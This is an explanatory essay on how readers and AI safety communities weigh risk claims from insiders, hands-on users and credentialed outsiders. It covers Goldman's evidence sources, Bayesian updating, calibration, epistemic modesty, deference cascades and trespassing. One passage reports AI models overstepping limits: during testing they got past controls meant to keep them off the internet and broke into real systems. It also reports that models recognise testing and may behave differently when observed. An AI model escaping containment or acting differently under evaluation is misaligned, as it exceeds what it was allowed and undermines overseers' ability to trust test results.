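# How AI safety communities weigh hands-on users and credentialed outsiders

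## What it takes to judge a risk claim you cannot check

People who follow the debate about severe risks from artificial intelligence (AI) cannot test most of the claims they hear. Few of them have access to unreleased models, and nobody can see ten years ahead. They therefore judge the speaker as well as the statement, using signals, which are observable features of a person or a text that a listener uses to guess whether a claim is true. Examples are a degree, a job, long use of the models or a history of good predictions. Deference is adopting a belief because someone else holds it, without checking the reasons. Everybody defers on most technical subjects, but deferring is hard when the people one might defer to disagree.

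Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after about three years as a researcher at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make an AI system's behaviour and goals match what people want. Within days, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that AI already does harm and carries real risks, but that nobody needs to worry about extinction by 2030.

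Later that month, the software engineer Alex Ewerlöf drew on four years of building with AI to argue in *Coding is NOT solved* (2026) that the models have made code much easier to produce but have not replaced the understanding engineers need to run it. Ewerlöf was writing about software, but the argument is relevant to Coxon's fear of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities. Coxon resigned over this fear, and a system that improved itself alone would need to be very good at engineering.

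Ewerlöf is a hands-on user whose claim rests on extensive direct use of AI models. Hubinger and Coxon are insiders, meaning current or former employees of an AI company who have or had access to unreleased models or private information. Marcus is a credentialed outsider, who has recognised qualifications but does not belong to the groups that work on severe AI risk. A reader who does not program and has never worked in a lab cannot test any of their claims.

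### The AI safety communities

Much of the argument over such claims takes place in the AI safety communities, the overlapping groups that work on severe AI risk and debate it in public. They meet mainly on three web forums, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, and many of their members work in AI companies and non-profits. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that these groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas come from effective altruism (a movement to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that present decisions should give great weight to the long-run future) and the study of threats to humanity's survival. Ahmed and colleagues name four activities that sustain it: AI forecasting, safety research, prize competitions, and community-building through web forums and career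 advice.

Wealthy technology donors helped AI safety communities spread by spending hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants over about a decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the result as a pipeline of talent into AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Researchers in these communities also built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, this freed them from academia's baggage but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. So when a lab researcher, a think-tank author and a government adviser give the same warning, they may all have learned it in the same place.

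### Three kinds of claim

How soon anyone can check a claim about AI risk depends mostly on whether it concerns present models, the next few years or catastrophe.

Claims about what models do now are the quickest to check, often within days or weeks if the company releases the model or discloses the facts. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic disclosed that month that its own models had entered real systems in three incidents during testing, and it reported a fourth in September. Agreement on what the incidents meant came more slowly, as Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* shows. Anthropic first described its cases as failures of operations more than of alignment, then in September emphasized the models' biased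 reasoning and recklessness. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, described the incidents so far as generally security incidents.

Outsiders can be unable to check even a claim about the present. OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, and only insiders could say how that model behaved. Models can also behave differently when observed. Coxon told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that models know when someone is testing them, which weakens the evidence from a passed test.

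Reports of what lab staff believe are also claims about the present. Marcus accepts that Coxon, after three years inside, can testify to the thinking at these companies, and Hubinger's post quickly corroborated Coxon's account. But the post supports only the claim that the staff are afraid, not that they are right to be.

Anyone can eventually check a claim about what models will do within a few years, if it is worded clearly. Coxon wrote that "these will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything", in a post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). The post gives no date for "soon" and no test for "anything", so in 2029 a supporter and a critic could both say that events had proved them right. A version that specified the systems an AI must break into, the help it may have and the deadline would leave much less to argue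 about. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026), the physicist Davila Montenegro asks for this kind of precision, arguing that a forecast needs a clearly defined event and that a credible one includes the observations that would change it.

Claims that AI will cause a catastrophe are the hardest to check. Davila Montenegro points out that predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is different from predicting that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards and that they will then eliminate humanity by that year. Each step requires its own argument. Multiplying guessed probabilities for the steps can mislead because the uncertainties may be linked. Researchers can still study the mechanisms and test the components. But Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that they cannot run the whole experiment, because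 testing to failure is unethical when failure could destroy a civilisation, so the evidence stays sparse and indirect.

Independent checking is rare even for the parts that researchers can study. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but the 95 percent confidence interval still puts the true share of papers with such a check below 28 percent.

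A speaker can be better qualified to judge some steps of a risk argument than others. Hubinger is well placed to describe how current models behave, and has some advantage in guessing what the next ones will do. Marcus objects to the last step, from a superintelligent system with hostile aims to human extinction. That step depends on how wars and societies work, and Marcus sees little reason to think that people at AI companies know more about those than anyone else.

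### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Philosophers have long asked how a layperson can judge an expert. Plato had Socrates wonder whether a layman can tell a real doctor from a pretender, and John Hardwig held in the 1980s that laypeople who rely on experts do so blindly. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) considered a novice who faces two experts with opposite views and has no opinion on the subject that they feel confident enough to use. Goldman lists five sources of evidence such a novice might still have.

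A novice can first compare the experts' arguments, though many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, the novice can take this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, of greater expertise. A polished debater can give the same impression. In the September dispute there was little to compare because, as Marcus complained, Coxon had not explained how the extinction would happen.

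Agreement among other experts is the next source of evidence, but more experts agreeing does not always make the evidence stronger. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so the agreement of ten followers adds nothing to the guru's own word.

The next kind of evidence is appraisal by people in a position to judge the experts. Goldman includes degrees, professional accreditation and work experience here, since each shows that some established authority found the person competent. An authority certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental, so a credential is itself a form of agreement and is only as reliable as the field that grants it. Seniority in a company works in a similar way. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, according to *The AI extinction warning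 that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). The remark will impress readers who think AI companies promote people for good judgement about risk, but the companies may promote them for other reasons.

Interests and biases are the fourth source, and often the easiest for a novice to learn about. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with non-profit sponsors, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Critics of AI companies also point to interests. On a programme carried by the public television station TPT, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar described the view of David Sacks, a venture capitalist and presidential adviser, that companies such as Anthropic make gloomy claims to promote their models and to shape regulation in their own favour. Ramkumar added that Coxon had left the company, which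 counts against that motive. Coxon resigned two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, though Axios also reported that he still holds equity in OpenAI. The other speakers have stakes too. Marcus had argued against the extinction case in print a year earlier and has a public position to defend, and Ewerlöf belongs to the trade that the slogan "coding is solved" devalues. Such stakes are a reason to trust a speaker less, but they do not make the opposite claim true.

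Goldman thinks the last source, a track record, may be the best. He argues that novices can use one even if they cannot judge an expert's claims when they are made, because a claim that only experts can assess now may be one that anyone can check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, and a novice can establish this without learning astronomy. The novice can then give some trust to people whom that astronomer trains or recommends. For AI, the method suits claims about present models and forecasts for the next few years, but not claims about catastrophe, because there are no past cases to show which speakers tend to be right.

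Goldman calls the outcome mixed. Using the five sources also takes some knowledge. For instance, a reader has to decide whether success in predicting test scores is evidence of skill in predicting wars.

### When a signal tracks accuracy

All five sources supply signals. Any signal tracks accuracy if it accompanies a larger share of true claims than of false ones. Knowing how common it is among true claims isn't enough. If 90 percent of true warnings about AI come from people with doctorates, and 90 percent of false warnings do too, a doctorate doesn't help tell them apart.

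Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, says how far a signal should move a listener:

odds after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if the claim is true ÷ chance of the signal if it is false)

If a reader gives a claim a 20 percent chance of being true, the odds are 1 to 4. Suppose the speaker has a feature shared by the speakers of 60 percent of true claims of this sort and 30 percent of false ones. The ratio of these two rates is 2, so the odds become 2 to 4, and the reader should now give the claim about a 33 percent chance. If the ratio were 1, the reader should stay at 20 percent.

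By the same formula in Goldman's analysis, a second expert's agreement supports a claim only if that agreement is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If the second expert would agree with the first 80 percent of the time in either case, the ratio is 1 and the reader's confidence stays at 33 percent. If the second expert would agree 80 percent of the time when the claim is true but only 40 percent when it is false, the odds double again and the reader's confidence rises to 50 percent. The second expert does not have to work in isolation, as long as they have some chance of catching the first one's mistake.

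Several well-known people sided with Coxon, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they didn't form their views independently. Coxon and Hubinger had worked at the same company. In *aog's Shortform*, the forum member aog finds views on human-level AI "suspiciously correlated", as if they spread more through social networks and popular writing than through independent reasoning. aog didn't measure this, but shared funding and forums make the impression plausible.

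Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher, is a somewhat different case because he changed his view. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe, but now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Someone who changes position has probably done some of the thinking independently. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called a 10 percent risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, a much wider group, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent. Together these provide more than one independent judgment, though fewer than the number of names suggests.

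### Calibration and the Brier score

Testing whether a signal tracks accuracy requires collecting claims with known outcomes and comparing the people who show the signal with those who do not. Web forum votes and forecasting tournament results could both be tested this way.

Calibration is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. A forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance to each of fifty events is well calibrated if about forty of them happen. If only thirty happen, the forecaster is overconfident. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. Someone who gives every day in a town a 30 percent chance of rain will be well calibrated if it rains there on 30 percent of days, but the forecast won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow.

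The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling cases apart. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Forecasters can be compared by their average score over many questions, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

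Neither measure helps much in judging a single forecast of catastrophe. Suppose one person gives extinction within ten years a 10 percent chance, as Hubinger roughly did, and another gives it 0.1 percent. If the decade passes safely, their Brier scores on the question are 0.01 and 0.000001, both excellent. The first person gave the safe outcome 90 percent and the second gave it 99.9 percent, a ratio of about 1.1, so a reader who began evenly divided between them should end at about 53 to 47 in favour of the second. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Evidence about who judges catastrophe well therefore has to come from people's records on claims that could be checked, and it is only as good as the assumption that their skill carries over.

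## Judging the argument instead of the speaker

Since nobody has a track record on catastrophe, many people in AI safety communities hold that a reader who has the whole argument should give little extra weight to the status of the person who made it. Zack Davis (2025) defends a strong version of this norm in *Critic contributions are logically irrelevant*, a LessWrong post responding to complaints about people who criticise posts but seldom write any. A commenter had caught a mathematical error in one of Davis's posts. Davis argues that the correction would have been worth just as much from someone who never went to school, from a language model, or from a program that printed random characters and happened to produce the right sentence.

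The usual source for the norm is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong.

### From truth to argument to expert belief

In Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), a listener named Arthur hears surprising claims about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. Neither gives reasons, and Arthur gives Barry's claim a 90 percent chance of being true and Charles's 10 percent. David and Ernie then each make a surprising claim about physics. David gives a detailed argument with references, while Ernie's argument requires several leaps of faith. Arthur again assigns 90 percent to David's claim and 10 percent to Ernie's.

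The difference between authority and argument appears when Arthur asks for whatever was missing. If Barry and Charles both produce full, equally good technical cases and the references check out, Barry is at most slightly more credible. If David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, David is still much more credible. Someone who knows a speaker's authority can therefore still learn from the argument, but authority adds little once the full argument is known.

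Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10 percent of the night. While it runs, the pavement is slippery 90 percent of the time. A person who knows only that it is night should estimate a 9 percent chance (0.1 × 0.9) that the pavement is slippery. A person who sees the sprinkler running should estimate 90 percent, and learning that it is night should not change that estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In probability terms, the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

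Expert opinion fits a similar chain:

truth → argument → expert belief

A true claim tends to have good arguments in its favour, and experts come to believe it because they meet those arguments. A listener who knows only what the expert believes has to reason backwards: the expert has probably seen good evidence, so the claim is probably true. A listener who has the argument already stands at the middle of the chain, and the expert's belief adds nothing:

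P(true | argument, expert belief) = P(true | argument)

The bar means "given". The equation is exact only if the truth influences the expert's belief solely through that argument, and Yudkowsky accepts that it never quite holds in practice. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a single step may require intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky would therefore trust a statement about probability slightly more from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than from himself, though he did find a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

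Missing counterevidence has mattered in the debate about AI. In the 2000s some writers were confident of a fast take-off, in which AI quickly passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Ben Garfinkel argues in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that this confidence was unreasonable at the time, because the case had gaps that its supporters had not addressed. A reader in 2005 could have checked every step of the written argument without noticing those gaps. When others later published arguments for a slower take-off, a number of readers moved towards that view.

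The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, saying that people rarely give full technical cases to audiences able to follow them, and often present only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people who can partly evaluate an argument usually still give authority too much credit. Seventeen years later, another commenter worried about the opposite mistake, saying that popular cranks debate better than most experts and that their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical points.

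### How well a reader has to check

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how good readers are at checking arguments. A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose credentialed speakers are right 80 percent of the time and uncredentialed speakers 60 percent, so the odds that a claim is true are 4 to 1 for the first group and 3 to 2 for the second. Suppose also, for simplicity, that an argument is sound only when its claim is true, and that every true claim has a sound argument. A reader checks the argument for one of these claims and finds it sound.

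If the reader's checks are right 95 percent of the time, the reader is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times as likely to judge a true claim sound as to judge a false one sound. By Bayes' rule, a verdict of "sound" then raises prior odds of 4 to 1 and 3 to 2 to 76 to 1 and 57 to 2, respectively. If the checks are right only 60 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and the same prior odds rise to 6 to 1 and 9 to 4.

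| How often the reader's checks are right | Belief in the credentialed speaker's claim | Belief in the uncredentialed speaker's claim |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 80% | 60% |
| 60% | 86% | 69% |
| 95% | 99% | 97% |

The credential makes little difference for a careful reader. The chance of error is 1.3 percent with it and 3.4 percent without, which can still matter when a mistake would have serious consequences. For a weak checker, the credential makes a difference of 17 percentage points, almost as much as before the check.

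The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the reader is as likely to misjudge one speaker's argument as the other's when their claims are both true or both false. This assumption can easily fail, because experts may make subtler mistakes or a title may make the reader less careful. If the reader accepts 20 percent of the credentialed speaker's false arguments instead of 5 percent, the ratio for that speaker falls from 19 to 4.75 and the reader's belief ends at 95 percent, slightly below the figure for the uncredentialed speaker.

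So the norm suits readers who can check the argument themselves. Davis also accepts that a commenter's history is useful evidence when a reader is unsure what a comment is worth. One reply to the post points out that a reader who cannot do the mathematics can accept a correction from a known mathematician, but must work through a stranger's correction or wait for someone else to do so. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, added that checking takes time. Criticism is often quicker to write than to assess, so people look for signs that a critic is worth the effort.

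Many warnings about AI give even a skilled reader little to check. Outsiders have to take an insider's private evidence on trust. And when a warning comes without an argument, as Coxon's looked to Marcus, readers can't judge it separately from the person who gave it.

### When a convincing argument is no evidence

A reader who judges arguments correctly only half the time learns nothing from judging them. Scott Alexander describes being in this position with ancient history in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first published in 2013. As a young man, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found the case obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, and so did the replies to the rebuttals.

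Alexander began to doubt these arguments after reading other cranks. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so most of the arguments that had seemed practically proven had to be wrong. He concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless in this field and decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now offers him a good argument that the early Bronze Age was quite different from the standard account, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

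Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and reserves this refusal for unfamiliar fields full of deceptive arguments. He also sees a drawback to it, because people who never learn to distrust arguments, though more likely to fall for pseudohistory or quack medicine, are the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

A newcomer who is convinced by the case that AI could cause human extinction, and then equally convinced by the case against it, has learned mostly that they can't yet judge these arguments well. But if everyone had responded by deferring to the established view, nobody would have worked on AI risk in the years when most experts ignored it.

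### The dispute over modesty

Alexander defers in a few treacherous fields. Others in these communities would defer in almost every field, a position they call epistemic modesty. LessWrong's *Modest Epistemology* describes it as the view that people should move towards the average opinion even when they have strong arguments for their own. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about this in their debate over how suddenly AI would surpass humans. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Modest Epistemology*, Hanson thought that even irrational people gain by moving towards each other's opinions, while Yudkowsky saw little reason to move towards an irrational person's.

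Gregory Lewis (2017) argues for the strong version in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. In Lewis's example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees and have told each other everything they know about one tree. Adam is 80 percent sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees should say 60 percent, because over thousands of such cases, splitting the difference produces smaller errors than always siding with either of them. Adam should say 60 percent too, since an opinion is no more accurate for being Adam's own. Lewis adds that Adam should not adjust the average for the shape of the leaves, because the leaves are already the reason for Adam's 80 percent and would be counted twice.

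Where real experts exist, Lewis compares the amateur to a sundial and the expert to an atomic clock, because nobody who can read the clock needs the sundial. The practical rule is to find the group best placed to answer, believe what its members agree on, and have little confidence in any answer if they disagree. A person who thinks the experts have overlooked a powerful argument should show it to them. If it doesn't persuade them, it was probably weaker than it seemed.

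Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year, argues that trust in an established group should depend on its incentives. Thousands of traders can profit by correcting a wrong share price, so an amateur should not expect to find one. But the governors of the Bank of Japan earned no bonus for better policy, and nobody outside could overrule them. Yudkowsky sided with economics bloggers who thought the bank was creating too little money, and felt vindicated when the bank changed its policy and the economy grew.

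Yudkowsky also objects to the modest habit of treating oneself as a typical member of some broad group. Dreamers usually believe they are awake, so a person who considered only that they were "someone who believes they are awake" would have to allow about a one in three chance of being asleep, even though waking people have plenty of other evidence. In the book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he does not recommend immodesty as a general policy either, because people overcorrect in both directions. He advises readers to bet on every question whose answer they will learn, to find out how far they can trust themselves.

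The discussion under *In defence of epistemic modesty* narrowed the disagreement. Lewis took Yudkowsky's side to be claiming that expert groups are wrong fairly often in ways a careful outsider could see, and that the outsider can reliably tell when. The second claim is harder to defend. A critic of the book made a similar point in a comment on its last chapter. If 100 untried ideas look good and only five are, explaining why society would have missed the good ones does not help anyone tell them from the other 95.

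One commenter thought Yudkowsky's circle had a very good record, but Lewis saw one big success, on AI, and little else. Lewis also thought the Bank of Japan was a weak example because Yudkowsky had taken the argument from a recognised authority. Lewis added that single cases could not settle the matter and that a clear track record would be better evidence.

A serious problem with modesty is that somebody has to choose the experts. Lewis considers a person in the early 1940s who asks whether explosives will soon become vastly more powerful. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose between them, the person needs some idea of whether the question is about explosives or physics. Lewis suggests asking which group changes its mind when the two meet, or what a third party with access to both decides. The American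 and German governments, for instance, acted on the physicists' view.

On AI risk, a reader could defer to machine learning researchers, safety researchers, or scholars of war and politics, among others. A reader who chooses among them has already taken a position on which step of the argument is most in doubt. This does not refute modesty, but deferring still requires some of the judgement it was supposed to replace.

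### How one opinion can look like many

Averaging works because different people make different mistakes. If eleven jurors are each right 60 percent of the time and decide independently, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time. In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, the philosopher Marc-Kevin Daoust also uses juries to argue that modesty can be reasonable for people who reason together.

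Deference can destroy this advantage without anyone noticing. In Lewis's example, Adam says 80 percent. Beatrice privately thinks 40 percent, but averages that with Adam's figure and says 60. Charlie also privately thinks 40, averages that with the stated 80 and 60, and says 60. The three private opinions average 53 percent, but Charlie has counted Adam's one and a half times because Beatrice's figure already included it.

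The error grows as more people join. Suppose seventeen others follow, each privately at 40 percent and each averaging that with everything said so far. Each will also say 60 percent. The group's stated average is then 61 percent, while its private average is 42. Nineteen of the twenty privately think the claim is more likely false than true, but all twenty say it is more likely true. An outsider who counted heads would mistake this deference cascade for strong agreement.

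An AI safety researcher described on the EA Forum how something like this could happen to ideas. A blog post offers an intuition for some claim, and readers decide that it is worth looking into. Others notice how many people are looking into it and infer that it is probably plausible. Then researchers begin work that takes the claim for granted, and it becomes the mainstream view although nobody has defended it rigorously. The researcher takes the risk seriously, putting the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 percent, but advises the community to stop treating its own agreement as expert consensus and to give more weight to claims that have survived peer review by outsiders. One objection is that this approach would have stopped the study of AI risk before it began. The researcher replies that people can have good reason to investigate an idea long before they have good reason to believe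 it.

Lewis had already complained that the same communities preach independent thought while deferring heavily to a few "thought leaders". If that is right, deferring more to insiders would worsen the problem, and any benefit from more deference would have to come from listening to experts who formed their views elsewhere.

It also helps to trace claims to their origin, which can require questioning the speaker. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT (2025) rejects the idea that readers who have a text can ignore the thinking behind it. In one example, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, so David has one witness rather than the two he thinks he has. Someone can discover this only by questioning Carol and Bob, which is why TsviBT wants people to stake their reputations on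 what they assert and to answer questions about it. In TsviBT's view, there is nobody to question about text from a language model.

Lewis's remedy is to keep two numbers, one for what a person thinks "by my lights" and one for what they think after allowing for everyone else's opinion. The first is usually more useful to publish, since others can average it without counting anyone's opinion twice. Claire Zabel, commenting on the essay, said that people in these communities call the two "impressions" and "beliefs", but that she rarely saw anyone elsewhere distinguish them.

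Individuals have a motive to blend their own judgment with other people's. Another commenter simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow one after another, each mixing their own observation with the average so far. The more weight people gave to the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the truth. Yet unless the crowd was already giving the average more than about 78 percent of the weight, any one member did better by copying it. The results are unpublished and depend on the model's assumptions, but the same conflict is plausible on a forum, where a member who copies the consensus gains by sounding right and everybody else loses an independent guess. A reader who sees only "10 percent chance of extinction" cannot tell whether it is an independent guess or an average of other people's.

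## What formal credentials are worth

Readers who defer to others usually choose whom to believe by credentials such as a degree, a university post or a list of publications. AI safety communities give credentials little weight when deciding who may join their discussions, but more when a famous scientist agrees with them.

### Earning trust on the forums

To join the Alignment Forum, the more selective offshoot of LessWrong, people must first gain "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, according to Transformer. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough.

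The rule fits the norm of judging arguments instead of speakers, and it lets self-taught researchers join. But membership then becomes a credential too, and its value depends on the judgement of the members who grant it.

Many LessWrong members openly doubt academic qualifications. When one commenter argued that the people worth deferring to are those with industry experience or academic qualifications, others heavily downvoted the comment. Someone replied that a student can finish a doctorate in machine learning without hearing about the risks of human-level AI. The commenter answered that members still go to a doctor when they are ill, and that few people have time to work out from scratch whether a stranger reasons well.

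Yet endorsements from eminent scientists have helped these communities a good deal. Critics used to complain that hardly any modern machine learning experts shared the communities' fears. The forum post *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* describes how Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio made the field more credible by speaking up. Both helped develop deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies current AI. A friend of the post's author was unconvinced by the alignment community's arguments until he heard Hinton.

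Someone who distrusts credentials can consistently cite Hinton to rebut the claim that no expert believes in the danger, because one counterexample is enough. But anyone who treats Hinton's opinion as evidence of the danger also has to count the opinions of equally qualified sceptics as evidence against it.

### Pioneers who disagree

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He does not think AI could threaten humanity's existence, but Hinton and Bengio do. All three have worked on neural networks for decades, LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group, and Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. Because their credentials are so similar, a reader can't use them to judge who is right.

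Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a pioneer has a 60 percent chance of endorsing the case for extinction risk if it is sound and a 40 percent chance if it is not. Each endorsement multiplies the odds that the case is sound by 1.5, and each rejection divides them by 1.5. A reader who starts at 20 percent and counts only Hinton and Bengio, who endorse it, ends at 36 percent. Including LeCun, who rejects it, lowers that to 27 percent, the same as after a single endorsement. The calculation treats the three opinions as independent, which gives them too much weight because these people have worked so closely together.

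*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* considers how much weight the pioneers' views deserve. The three kept believing in neural networks through years when most researchers preferred other methods, and they turned out to be right. But the post argues that they were partly right for the wrong reason, because they chose neural networks for being like the brain, while the networks probably succeed for mathematical reasons that nobody understood well at the time. One commenter was unconvinced, pointing out that the pioneers had copied the brain because it was highly capable and had found highly capable networks.

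The post also says that the pioneers know less about the details of the newest models than the people building them, and that they, like almost everyone else, failed to foresee the recent acceleration. Its author would still give them more weight than most sources, but would give any single expert less weight on this subject than on most others. On that view, the friend was right to take Hinton seriously but changed his mind too much.

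### Who counts as an expert on AI risk

A larger group would depend less on the views of three people, but somebody has to decide who belongs in it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had to decide this for the Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which ran in late 2025 with 272 people from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, see the other answers and may revise their own.

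Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role, for example at an AI lab, a safety organisation, a government agency or a university, or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They did not need a degree. Unreviewed papers counted if they had circulated well and there was evidence that others had used them. Like the Alignment Forum's rule, this rewards work that people in the field have noticed. The co-authors, many of whom sat on the panel, include a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded.

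Almost all the participants (269) had the required job experience, and 228 met both criteria. Of the 227 who named a type of employer, 102 (45 percent) worked at universities and 54 (24 percent) at other research organisations. Only nine (4 percent) worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. The panel's answers therefore come mostly from people without access to unreleased systems.

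On average, the panel gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments continued their current practices. The highest figure in the study's list of the five most severe risks was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than 100 billion dollars, so these are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

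Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts are risk specialists without a proven forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The entry criteria could add to this bias. Someone who left the field after a few months because they found the case for AI risk weak would meet neither the two-year nor the three-paper criterion. The panel can describe what people who work on AI risk believe, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if sceptics were as likely to stay in the field.

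### Epistemic trespassing

Members of the Delphi panel estimated severity only for the risks they said they knew about. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) explains why experts should be this careful. He uses "trespasser" for someone who is competent in one field but passes judgement in another where they are not. Linus Pauling won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace, then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. Researchers who tested the treatment did not find the effects he had promised.

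Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Pauling's knowledge of chemistry gave him neither in cancer medicine. Experts can also trespass into other fields without noticing, because many questions draw on several fields. To explain the dinosaurs' extinction, for instance, researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized" and thinks specialists should usually become less confident when they realise they are answering one with the resources of a single field.

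The question of whether AI will cause human extinction spans machine learning, computer security, virology, military strategy and politics. Nearly everyone who confidently answers yes or no is judging some matters outside their expertise.

Ballantyne considers three excuses for trespassing. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most scientists would say of astrology, but outsiders often dismiss a field they don't understand. Another is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the matter, in which case the trespasser needs to explain why informed people are still arguing about it.

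Ballantyne expects the most common excuse to be that skills carry over from one field to another. Skills do sometimes carry over between nearly identical tasks. In a 1941 experiment, Ohio schoolboys fired a BB gun at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots than the others to hit it again. But Ballantyne cites research suggesting that transfer between different fields is much harder, and that people who fail at it often believe they have succeeded.

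Ballantyne leaves experts some respectable options. They can learn the other field properly, investigate a question without holding a firm opinion on it, or make a conditional claim of the form "if the other field shows X, then Y follows".

Not everyone accepts the argument against epistemic trespassing, which means judging questions outside one's own field. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Defenders of epistemic modesty face the same difficulty when they have to choose whom to believe. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the skills and evidence they need more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that a justified trespasser must also know when and to whom to defer.

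### Cantrill on AI pioneers

In *Fool's Expertise* (2026), published on the blog The Observation Deck, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill makes a similar complaint about people who predict that AI will destroy humanity. He wrote it after listening to an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein kept asking Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, how he could disagree with pioneers such as Hinton. Huang replied that Hinton's predictions had been wrong before. Cantrill agrees but thinks Huang should have explained that they were wrong because Hinton makes claims far outside his field.

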